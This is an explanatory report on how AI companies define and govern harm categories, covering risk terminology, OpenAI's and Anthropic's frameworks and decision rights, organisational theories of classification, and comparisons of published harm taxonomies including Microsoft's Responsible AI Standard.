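# How AI companies decide what counts as a harm: ethics offices, research teams and the evidence on their influence

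## What a harm taxonomy is and who works on it inside a company

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of the kinds of harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may cause. It defines each kind and distinguishes it from similar ones. Each entry is called a harm category, such as discrimination or emotional reliance on a chatbot. Companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, keep several of these lists. Their staff use them to choose what to test before a release, which requests a model should refuse, which complaints to investigate and which events to report. A harm that isn't listed may still get attention, but often nobody is responsible for looking for it. It therefore matters who writes the entries, who can remove them, and whether the people a company hires to think about harm have any say.

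Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, write that no field has an agreed list of harms and that writers rarely define the word precisely. One of the fuller public attempts at a list comes from outside the companies. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) used a public repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to identify nine broad types of harm, from physical and psychological to political and environmental, which they split into sixty-nine narrower ones. Most of the work went into deciding where one type ended and another began. Members of the group labelled the same incidents separately, compared their answers and rewrote definitions where they disagreed, producing over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds. The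 resulting list puts damage to a person's health and damage to public health under different headings, for example. Nobody outside the group had tried the list when they published it, so it was not yet known how consistently other people would apply it.

### Hazard, harm, risk and dangerous capability

People who argue about these lists often use four words as if they were one.

Harm is damage that somebody suffers, such as when police arrest the wrong person because a facial recognition system produced a false match. Abercrombie and colleagues also let their annotators mark a harm as "potential" when reports suggest it is reasonably likely to occur.

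In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias for or against certain groups. The hazard exists even if nobody has yet used the model for anything important.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The same biased model poses a small risk when it suggests film titles and a large one when it ranks job applicants for a hundred employers.

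A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would make grave harm easier to cause, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This finding is about the model's abilities and doesn't identify a victim or estimate the probability of harm.

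Even careful writers use terms for harm differently. In *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reserves "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger. A near miss is therefore a hazard under the OECD's definition, while an engineer would look for the faulty part behind it. An entry's status can also change over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, classifies some emerging risks as already causing documented harms and others as uncertain but possibly severe.

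### Four kinds of list

Researchers publish taxonomies to classify what could go wrong. These taxonomies can be broad because listing a harm doesn't automatically trigger any action. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) sorts written statements of risk using a taxonomy from Google DeepMind. That taxonomy's categories include representation and toxicity, misinformation, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

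A content policy is narrower than a harm taxonomy and more binding. It contains the rules on what a model may say or help with, and the people who train models, moderate conversations and close accounts all work from it. Anthropic's Usage Policy and OpenAI's Model Spec are public examples, and the chatbot rules that leaked from Meta in 2025 were an internal one. A research paper can use "sexual content" as a heading, but the people who draft a policy have to decide which sentences a model may say to which users, so that moderators can apply it.

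Severe-risk frameworks cover a few catastrophic dangers, set thresholds for them and specify what happens when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of about 2021) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Severe means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Discrimination in hiring would probably fail this test however many people it hurt, because employers were already discriminating long before 2021 and the damage builds up slowly.

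OpenAI has a second severe-risk document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The framework's threshold for severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Harmful manipulation is one of its four categories, although OpenAI had taken persuasion off its own list in 2025. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm at once, and neither is fixed. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for things like existential threats, and leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts.

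The remaining kind of list is the set of questions a product team must answer before launch. Abercrombie and colleagues note that Microsoft has published guidance to help product teams model the harms of what they build. These review rules may also name who signs off. In 2021 the Software Alliance, an industry body, advised that company leadership should be accountable for "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025) repeats this advice for makers of medical AI.

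### Who works on the lists, and what they want from a category

An ethics office, whatever the company calls it, sets or applies rules on the social effects of products. Moss and Metcalf's *Ethics Owners*, a study based on interviews and observation in Silicon Valley, describes people whose job is to turn public pressure into company practice. In corporate usage, owning a project means being responsible for it, often across several divisions, as Metcalf, Moss and boyd explain in *Owning Ethics*. That responsibility need not come with authority over any of the divisions. Ethics staff tend to want a category of harm wide enough to include people who never signed up for the product, but they have trouble getting one because the company's data describe its users. Moss and Metcalf also found that colleagues may regard ethics staff as a compliance function or an annoyance.

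A research team studies harms, capabilities or safety, publishes or advises on them, and usually wants categories it can measure. Trust and safety staff, who moderate content and act against abusive accounts, want categories that different reviewers would apply the same way. Both preferences can conflict with the ethics office's concern with diffuse harms, which are seldom the easiest to count or to spot in a single message.

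Lawyers look for a category that matches a statute and does not read as an admission. Public policy staff, who deal with governments, prefer wording that regulators already use and that the company can defend at a hearing. OpenAI's statutory framework, which includes a casualty figure and a dollar figure, is an example of such wording.

Product leaders want harm categories that are clear, easy to check and unlikely to delay a release. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles across several countries. About 77% of those surveyed said they or their team struggled with a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. One interviewee complained that promotions depend on shipping. Some, mostly at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with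 the ethics. The managers saw themselves as guardrails who uphold standards set above them, although other employees often see them as the gatekeepers of a launch. Many of these people work in retail, finance or manufacturing and only use AI tools, so the findings are better evidence about the profession than about the leading AI laboratories.

Above them, the chief executive has to weigh a category against revenue and competitors, and wants a list that is workable for the company. A board mostly wants assurance that management followed its own procedure and that no neglected category will ruin the company. These tendencies all follow from each group's responsibilities, and individuals depart from them.

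### Three decision rights

Decision rights over harm categories are three formal powers: to define a category, to judge whether a case falls under it, and to stop a launch because of it. These powers do not always go together, as OpenAI's published rules show.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. The group also judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It cannot stop a release on its own, because OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. A committee of the board oversees the result. In the original 2023 design, researchers were a step further from the decision than the advisory group, since the Preparedness team ran evaluations and reported to that group.

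The power to change a list can be just as narrowly held. OpenAI names those who may propose changes to its statutory framework: the advisory group, the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness, the chief officers for information security and compliance, the general counsel, and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the framework needs. Material changes then go before a committee of the parent foundation's board and the board of the Irish subsidiary. An ethics specialist or policy staff member who wanted a new category would have to persuade someone with the right to propose it.

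Moderators judge thousands of cases under categories they did not write, and a researcher can define a category that no reviewer ever applies. A head of product can postpone a launch without citing any category. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This authority does not include a direct veto over a release.

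*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) insists on this difference. It does not count recommending a stop, requesting a delay or publishing a concern as control. It requires a named person who can stop a system, and proof that somebody has used or tested the stop. Descriptions of corporate vetoes deserve the same scrutiny. *SCOR* (2025) cites the software company SAP, which has both an external AI ethics advisory board and an internal ethics committee, then describes an oversight board that can veto deployments. That veto is part of an illustrative scenario, so it is not evidence that anyone at SAP has blocked a product.

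### Tests for influence, disbandment and capture

Three words carry most of the dispute over ethics and safety teams, and each needs a test that a claim could fail.

Influence means that a decision changed because of the team. Showing this requires knowing what the company intended, what the team objected to, what the company then did, and why another cause, such as a lawsuit, a bad headline or a rival's release, doesn't explain the change equally well. Neither attendance at meetings nor a published taxonomy is enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a usable measure, the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of launches stopped. They also warn that a company may log a real objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change the outcome. Their count misses influence that leaves no record, as when product managers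 drop a bad idea because they know the ethics office will object.

Disbandment is harder to establish than headlines suggest. A company disbands a team when it ends the unit, and transfers a team when it moves the people and their duties under another manager. A team that loses half its staff but keeps its name and task has shrunk. Real cases mix these changes. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and reassigned its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage. The duties moved at least on paper, but whether the work survived depends on who now does it, how much time they have, and what became of the team's decision rights. For example, the head of Preparedness had a right to propose changes to the statutory list of risks.

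Capture means steering a body that is meant to check a company toward that company's interests. Showing it requires evidence that the body is dependent and that its conclusions were altered. Dependence is easier to show. Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers who are neither paid by the organisation nor answerable to it, and internal challengers whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision. By that standard almost every employee of an AI company is dependent to some degree, so dependence alone does not establish capture. Abercrombie and colleagues took no company or government money for their taxonomy, citing research that projects funded by big technology companies can lean towards favourable evaluations. In November 2026 four outside organisations began assessments inside OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of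 interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Those assessors depend on OpenAI for access, but calling them captured would also require evidence such as a draft finding softened before publication, or a more favourable verdict on OpenAI than on a comparable company that did not let them in.

### Why outsiders see so little

Evidence of that quality rarely becomes public. Employees commonly sign confidentiality agreements, and companies edit what they publish. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its test results to protect intellectual property or safety, and Anthropic removes some details of training methods and partner organisations from the risk reports it publishes. Under legal privilege, courts in many countries cannot normally compel a company to hand over confidential exchanges with its lawyers about legal advice, so when lawyers help to draft a harm category, the argument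 over its wording may never become public.

Companies also choose what to disclose. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings required by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after the event, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. Filings covered the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

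Language models did most of the coding, with human checks. The result depends partly on how finely the risks are divided. If any mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure, the share of missed incidents would fall from 50% to 26%. A more important limit is that securities law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, so a company can lawfully leave a harm that costs it nothing out of a filing, even if it lists that harm internally. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, but not to the public or anyone else.

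## What theories of organisations predict

Little of the argument over a harm category becomes public, so outsiders can explain almost any outcome after the fact. A company might drop a category because of commercial pressure, a lawyer's caution or an honest change of mind. Sociologists studied how hospitals, schools and employers make their lists and rules before AI companies existed, and we can use their theories to form expectations before looking at the evidence. Most of these theories were not about AI, so applying them here is an inference, and each theory needs a possible finding that would count against it.

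### Who writes the categories

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications of diseases, races and nursing work. They describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally the boxes would follow consistent principles, never overlap and cover everything. They found no working system that did all three and doubt that one could exist.

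They found a lot of bargaining and improvisation instead. The first International Classification of Diseases, the list that health authorities use to record causes of death, had about 200 entries because no more would fit on the large census sheets of the time. At one health insurer, doctors wanted many narrow categories so that they could bill for each procedure, while hospital administrators and data entry staff wanted fewer, broader ones, but outsiders saw only the forms and the codebook.

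People later forget the bargain behind the categories, which remain in software and paperwork, where they are slow and expensive to change. Bowker and Star hold that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They think this is unavoidable but still an ethical choice. Cases that fit no category go under a heading such as "not elsewhere classified" or go unrecorded.

If this theory is right, a harm taxonomy should reflect who drafted it and what their tests and forms could handle. It should omit harms that none of the drafters needed to count. A list by company lawyers and engineers should differ in coverage from one by outside researchers, and if the two covered the same harms in the same detail, that would count against the theory. Bowker and Star warn against simply deducing a classification from the alliances behind it, so the prediction is about tendencies across many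 lists, which makes it harder to refute.

The sociologist Andrew Abbott is more specific about who does the bargaining. *The System of Professions* (1988) describes occupations competing for jurisdiction, meaning control over a kind of problem. Psychotherapists, for example, took over work from the clergy, while lawyers and accountants reached a settlement. Professions have an advantage because their knowledge is abstract enough for them to redefine new problems as their own. New technology starts contests by weakening an old claim or creating new work to claim. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a 1986 paper on American and English lawyers, Abbott calls this competition "the determining fact in the history of professions".

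Emotional reliance on a chatbot is a new problem of this kind. A psychologist might define it as dependence and measure it with a questionnaire, a moderator might look for a type of message, and a lawyer might treat it as a foreseeable injury to a customer. On Abbott's account, whichever group takes control of the problem will define it to suit its own methods. It would count against the theory if responsibility for harms regularly passed from an ethics office to, say, a security team without changing how the harms were defined and tested for.

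Ethics specialists have a weak claim in this contest. In Data & Society's *Too Big a Word*, Moss and Metcalf identify four things people mean by "ethics" in technology: moral justice, corporate values, legal risk and compliance. Lawyers and compliance staff already have a good claim to the last two. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review of Abbott's book of the same name, warns that a field without an agreed vocabulary is vulnerable to neighbouring fields.

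A profession can also lose work by codifying it successfully. Cataloguing passed to clerical staff once librarians had codified it, and ethics specialists who turn their judgement into a checklist could lose the work to the product managers who fill in the checklist. The reviewer's main reservation about Abbott's theory is that it predicts where contests over work will break out but not who will win them.

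### What a list changes in daily work

A company can also write a category and then do very little with it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from what its staff actually do. They argue that many organisations adopt formal structure because outsiders regard it as proper, rather than because it coordinates work, which is the usual explanation. Having the right procedures "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", and brings support whether or not the procedures work.

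Meeting outside expectations often conflicts with efficiency. Organisations cope by letting their everyday work differ from their formal structure, which is known as decoupling. Managers inspect less and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a teaching policy but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. Decoupling differs from ethics washing in that it doesn't require anyone to lie.

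Ali and colleagues apply the idea to technology companies. Staff sometimes ignore a published policy, and sometimes follow it faithfully even though it has little effect on the outcome it is supposed to produce. Drawing on the organisational theorists Bromley and Powell, they consider the second problem likely in AI ethics, because results are hard to measure and public demands for transparency make open neglect look like a moral failure.

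The theory predicts that companies' lists of harms will become more similar and will change in response to new laws and public worries, while tests, refusals and launch dates change much less. Companies should find it easier to report how many reviews they have completed than how much harm they have prevented. Closing a purely formal ethics office should make little difference to the products. Evidence against the theory would include a company postponing a launch because of a newly added category of harm, or products becoming clearly less safe after an ethics office closed.

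This is in some tension with Bowker and Star, whose account implies that lists will differ depending on who drafts them. Both could be right if companies use the same headings but define them differently, so the definitions are worth comparing as well as the headings.

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) extends the argument to what happens when a company's own structures come up in court. The book is about American civil rights law, which bans discrimination at work in very general terms and leaves employers to decide what compliance looks like. Employers set up policies and grievance procedures, which spread from one workplace to another. When workers sued, the employers' lawyers cited these procedures as a defence.

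In a review of *Working Law*, the sociologist Frank Dobbin notes that judges define compliance only in response to what these lawyers put before them. Another review of the book says that, over time, courts came to equate the internal programmes with compliance. Edelman calls this the endogeneity of law, meaning that organisations help shape the meaning of the laws that govern them.

AI law also contains broad terms, such as "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act. Edelman's account suggests that regulators and courts will gradually accept companies' own frameworks as the standard and adopt their categories. A court that held a company liable even though it had followed its own framework would be evidence against this prediction, as would a regulator that insisted on a category companies had left out.

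The law may already have overridden OpenAI's preference, since harmful manipulation is in the company's statutory framework but not in its Preparedness Framework. The strength of this evidence depends on how far companies shaped the EU code of practice that contains the category.

### Which concerns get a hearing

*Owning Ethics*, by Metcalf, Moss and boyd, traces the cause to three beliefs that are common in the technology industry and that ethics work tends to absorb. Meritocracy is the belief that the most able people rise, which makes it natural to trust clever employees to work out what is right. Technological solutionism is the belief that problems have technical fixes. Market fundamentalism is the belief that the market determines what is feasible, so ethical measures have to be compatible with the business. In Ali and colleagues' summary of the argument, these beliefs create pitfalls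 that can keep ethics staff from the broader aim of a more just world.

An ethics office working within these beliefs would give priority to harms that engineers can fix inside a product, such as error rates that differ between groups. It would have trouble with harms that come from the business model. Moss and Metcalf raise the question of whether gig work is justifiable if it gives governments a reason to cut public services, and they think a company's internal staff are least equipped to deal with such questions. A company would contradict the theory if it listed a harm with no technical remedy and gave up substantial revenue because of it, from a product that was otherwise doing well. Closing a failing product wouldn't count, since companies also find ethical reasons for doing that.

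In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) draws on interviews with 75 technologists to argue that ethical concerns carry more weight as knowledge when they resemble engineering, with numbers, standard documents or automated tools, than when they rest on somebody's own experience. One engineer disliked model cards, short documents describing a model's uses and limits, because two people might fill them in differently. His team was trying to have software produce the answers.

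Another interviewee, a woman of colour who was developing virtual-reality software, noticed that the software gave her white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that people with one hand could use. She cited research on why diversity brings users back, and when that failed she described her own experience. She was told that nobody had asked for this, and the hands were changed to grey.

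This example doesn't fit Widder's argument neatly, because the published research failed too. The team may simply have seen no paying customers for the feature. Widder also recruited some participants through referrals, and the sample included academics, activists and open-source contributors, so the interviews show how such dismissals happen but not how common they are.

Widder objects to treating numbers as the only respectable evidence, but not to measurement itself, and gives full credit to *Gender Shades*, in which Buolamwini and Gebru measured how facial recognition performed across gender and skin type. Witnesses later cited their results before the US Congress.

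This implies that a harm with a benchmark will be added to a harm taxonomy sooner, and stay in it through more revisions, than one known mainly from testimony. A category that a company added because users reported the harm, and kept for years without any metric, would be a counterexample.

### The case for internal specialists

There is a good case against the view presented so far, that ethics staff are there for show or gradually lose sight of what they came to do. Some of the best material for that case comes from the same writers.

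Bowker and Star studied a group of nursing researchers at the University of Iowa who worked with a large network of nurses to list 336 things that nurses do, from giving epidural painkillers to preparing patients for grief. Hospital records had largely ignored this work. One nurse said, "we were just thrown in with the cost of the room." The list gave nurses a way to document their work, compare it across hospitals and argue about its cost. It also made the work easier to supervise, as its designers knew. Nurses had little formal power, but they wrote the categories for their own work and had something to gain from them. Ethics specialists who write a company's definitions of harm could gain influence in a similar way, even if they have no right to stop a launch.

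Moss and Metcalf argue in *Too Big a Word* that compliance, though dull, is the main way an organisation requires everyone to take part and someone to make a decision. They doubt that demands for moral justice can succeed without internal procedures that turn them into visible and achievable goals. A review that every product has to pass also doesn't depend on whether a particular manager cares about ethics.

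Outside regulation gives a company's internal experts more influence. Dobbin's review describes workplace experts who could exaggerate employers' legal risk, and who found this harder once courts made it more difficult for workers to win. If AI companies work the same way, ethics and safety staff should gain influence when a law with real penalties takes effect and lose it when enforcement weakens. Even a structure that a company set up for show includes people with time and access, and some of them will take the job seriously. Ali and colleagues describe how such people can "recouple" policy and practice by naming a failing, proposing a remedy and persuading coworkers. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, treats as an open question the conditions under which symbolic structures might become effective.

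When Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams, it defended the decision by saying that it had moved people into the product teams that build the software. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a central office may first see a product when the design is nearly finished, whereas a colleague on the team hears about it while changes are still easy to make. Widder also sees a loss in the move, because scattered specialists find it harder to develop and defend their own standards, and they now report to product teams.

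This would be hard to settle by reasoning alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose counting changed decisions, which would help if a company kept the count before and after such a move. The optimistic case would be wrong if specialists with recognised expertise, a mandatory review and the law behind them still changed few commercially important decisions.

### The predictions compared

Several of these theories predict that companies will retreat from costly categories of harm, so a company deleting one from its list does little to show which theory is right. The theories differ more on who gets to write the list and on whether the wording or the daily practice weakens first.

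| Explanation | Who defines categories | Which harms are left out | What happens under commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories record past compromises | Whoever took part in drafting, within the limits of forms and software | Those no drafter needed to count | Old entries persist and new ones struggle to get in |
| Occupations compete | The occupation that wins the problem | Those no occupation can treat with its methods | Rivals with quicker or cheaper methods take over |
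| Formal structure drifts from practice | Companies, copying what outsiders expect | Few on paper, more in practice | The list stays and the practice gives way |
| Company procedures shape the law | Company lawyers and compliance staff, then courts and regulators | Those that existing procedures miss | Companies keep the procedures that protect them in court |
| Ethics work absorbs industry beliefs | Technical experts inside the company | Those with no technical fix or a costly remedy | Staff redefine the harm as something they can fix |
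| Numbers count for more than experience | People who can supply measurements | Those known mainly from testimony | Unmeasured harms go first |
| Specialists gain real power | Ethics and safety staff | Those beyond their expertise or legal backing | Categories hold where law or mandatory review supports them |

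## Comparing published lists of harms

Theories of organisations suggest that companies will copy the headings in one another's lists of harms but define them differently. Published lists are the easiest place to check this because anyone can read them. Researchers compare the lists using content analysis, a method of sorting text into categories and counting them.

Researchers comparing published lists of harms choose a set of documents and give each relevant passage a code, a short label such as "harassment". Some take their codes from an existing taxonomy, while others develop them as they read. They then merge codes that mean the same thing, group the remaining codes under broader headings and count how many documents contain each code. In careful studies, two people code the same text separately and discuss where they differ.

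Merging the lists takes the most judgement. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, point out that "privacy" can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. Whether these count as one risk or two depends on whether entries are grouped by wording or by meaning.

### Two lists by company researchers

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, leaks of private or sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from conversation with human-like systems, and harms to jobs, fair access and the environment. Many later researchers have used the list. All 23 authors were affiliated with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and three also with universities. They collected the risks from research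 on AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender, and linguistics, from civil society groups and news reports, and from their own experience. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and illustrated it with an invented dialogue.

Several of these harms would be expensive for DeepMind's parent company to fix, such as the environmental cost of running models and the effect of automation on the quality of jobs. Their inclusion is evidence that people on a company's payroll don't simply leave out whatever is costly. However, the list doesn't cover harms from training the models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, or risks that depend on abilities several years away. The paper states both limits. DeepMind also gave up little by publishing a long list, since it was only a research taxonomy.

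Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, set out to learn how computing researchers describe harm. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google. They searched a database of computing literature for phrases such as "algorithmic harm", which gave them 85 papers. They added 125 sources that they found through citations and the publications of other organisations, then dropped 38, leaving 172. Two of them recorded how each source defined harm. The group sorted the definitions into clusters, repeating the process three times, and where one term dominated a cluster they used it as the name. They arrived at five types:

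- **Representational harm:** a system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group, as when an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women.
- **Allocative harm:** a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs or housing, from people in marginalised groups.
- **Quality-of-service harm:** a system works less well for some groups, as when speech recognition makes more mistakes with their voices.
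- **Interpersonal harm:** technology damages relations between people or communities, for example by making stalking easier.
- **Social system harm:** effects on society as a whole, such as greater inequality.

They included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" in their search terms because these ideas already dominated the field. That choice made both likely to appear in the result. They acknowledge that academic papers leave out much of the work of community campaigners and reflect mainly Western views. They also worry that people who work from a list may stop imagining harms that aren't on it, a concern that applies to every list in this section.

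### What companies and governments prohibit

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* compares 16 policies from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The company documents are mostly acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model. The researchers left out severe-risk frameworks. They also left out Microsoft's policies, which they found too general.

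The researchers read every line themselves instead of using language models, which might have invented content. They identified 314 detailed risks, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four. The total makes the list look more extensive than it is, because 132 of the risks come from pairing items from two lists. For instance, pairing each way of violating privacy with each type of sensitive data produced 72 entries.

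The comparison between companies groups the 16 documents into 13 sets of policies. Some companies appear twice, such as OpenAI with its 2023 and 2024 rules, so the counts below refer to sets rather than companies.

| Category | Sets of company policies that include it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Harassment | 13 |
| Unauthorised privacy violations | 13 |
| Child sexual abuse content | 12 |
| Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property | 7 |
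| Unsafe operation of autonomous systems | 6 |
| Disrupting social order | 2 (DeepSeek and Baidu) |
| Non-consensual nudity | 1 (Stability AI) |
| Deterring democratic participation | 1 (OpenAI, 2024) |
| Disempowering workers | 0 |

Companies agree less on the details. Every set of policies prohibits harassment, but the researchers found 11 forms of it across the documents, from bullying to publishing someone's private details, and no company named more than six. This fits the expectation that companies use the same headings but cover different things under them, though the counts may overstate the differences, because a company that writes only "harassment" may mean all 11 forms.

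Some differences reflect the law. DeepSeek and Baidu each cover more than 90% of the categories in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Their policies also include prohibitions such as "subverting state power", which the researchers regard as censorship, so a longer list isn't always better. Other differences depend on the product. Stability AI, the only company to name non-consensual nudity, is known for its image generators. A company can also have different lists for different products, so it can be misleading to treat one as its only list. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models is more detailed than the terms for its own chatbot, while DeepSeek's licence is less detailed than its platform rules.

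Together, the companies' policies contain more categories than the governments' do. EU law mentions 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act attaches binding requirements to only seven. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* concludes that governments may have room to require more without adding to the burden on some companies. This doesn't quite follow, because forbidding customers to do something costs a company little, whereas a legal duty to prevent it could be expensive.

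Governments covered harms to workers more fully than companies did. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, warned against AI that undermines workers' rights, makes jobs worse or encourages excessive surveillance of staff. None of the nine companies prohibited such uses. DeepMind's researchers had listed damage to job quality as a harm in 2021, but neither of the Google policies in the comparison has a category for it. This is partly because the companies' policies are rules for customers. A company that sells automation is unlikely to forbid customers to automate work, and rules for customers are poorly suited to addressing the effects of the company's own business. A company could still forbid employers to use its models to spy on their staff.

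### Developers' warnings and recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* compares the risks developers warn about with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms reported in the news. The researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the website's template unfilled. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards. They used a language model to extract 2,863 distinct risks from these cards and checked samples by hand.

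Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing a model. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 44% of the risks they mentioned and 27% of the recorded incidents, while technical failures and limitations accounted for 37% and 24%. Developers wrote very little about malicious use by other people, which accounted for 4% of the risks they mentioned but 22% of the incidents, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

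This resembles Widder's finding that technologists give more weight to concerns that look like engineering. A simpler explanation is that a model card describes a model, and its author often can't know who will download it. Many authors are individuals with no ethics office to consult, so the catalogue is better evidence about the habits of developers in general than about decisions inside large AI companies.

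Incident records have gaps too. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents by hand and warn that the databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years, such as the loss of critical thinking, seldom appear. In the catalogue's comparison, socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in academic frameworks and 4% of incidents. Researchers may be worrying too much about these harms, or journalists may be missing them, and the counts don't show which.

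Li and colleagues also found that most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, such as someone whose face appears in a fake video. A company's data mostly describe its users, as Moss and Metcalf observed, so a team that looks for new categories of harm only in its customers' complaints will probably miss many of these victims.

The broadest comparison is the AI Risk Repository, a database run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By March 2026, Slattery and colleagues had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sorted most of them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The average framework covered eight subdomains, and the most comprehensive covered 20. More than three quarters of the frameworks covered failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7% covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and only 3% covered the welfare of AI systems.

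Outside researchers also leave out many harms, so a gap in a company's list doesn't by itself show that somebody suppressed a category. A gap is more suspicious when the company's researchers have already described the harm, as Google's did with job quality. The repository doesn't measure how likely or severe a risk is, and its authors haven't yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

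The repository's domains also have a corporate origin. Slattery and colleagues started from the DeepMind taxonomy and revised it until it fitted the risks they had collected, adding a domain for failures of AI systems. The catalogue uses both versions. Researchers looking for gaps in companies' thinking are therefore partly using categories that a company's employees wrote. The taxonomy has had considerable influence on the research field, but this doesn't show whether it changed any of Google's launches.

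### From a research idea to a rule at Microsoft

At Microsoft, one can trace a set of harm categories from research into a company rule. Shelby and colleagues credit Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with introducing allocative harm to machine learning researchers, and say that the distinction between allocative and representational harm became dominant from 2017. Crawford and Wallach worked at Microsoft Research at the time. The term "quality-of-service harm" came from Sarah Bird and colleagues, also at Microsoft, who were building software for checking fairness.

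The distinctions matter because a test for one of these harms can miss the others. A hiring tool that rejects qualified women causes allocative harm, and a speech recogniser that makes more errors with women's speech than with men's gives women worse service. An image search for chief executives that returns almost only men causes representational harm, even if it never denies a woman a job.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is its internal rulebook for building AI. The 2022 version had three fairness goals, which covered quality of service, the allocation of resources and opportunities, and outputs that stereotype, demean or erase people. The research very likely shaped these goals, given the close match in wording and the people involved.

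However, the title of Microsoft's goal names only three of the six kinds of representational harm that Shelby and colleagues list. It leaves out alienating a group, denying people the chance to define their own identity, and treating social categories as facts of nature. These three may be harder to test for, which would fit the idea that measurable harms get into rules first, but Microsoft may have had other reasons.

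### Who applies Microsoft's rules

Microsoft set up the Aether committee of researchers, engineers and policy specialists in 2017 to advise its leadership on AI. The Office of Responsible AI followed in 2019 and has more formal power. It is separate from the Ethics and Society team, which Microsoft closed in 2023. According to Microsoft's entry in the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international voluntary disclosure scheme, the office defines "restricted uses" of AI, which are subject to specific limits. Product teams also have to notify it of "sensitive uses".

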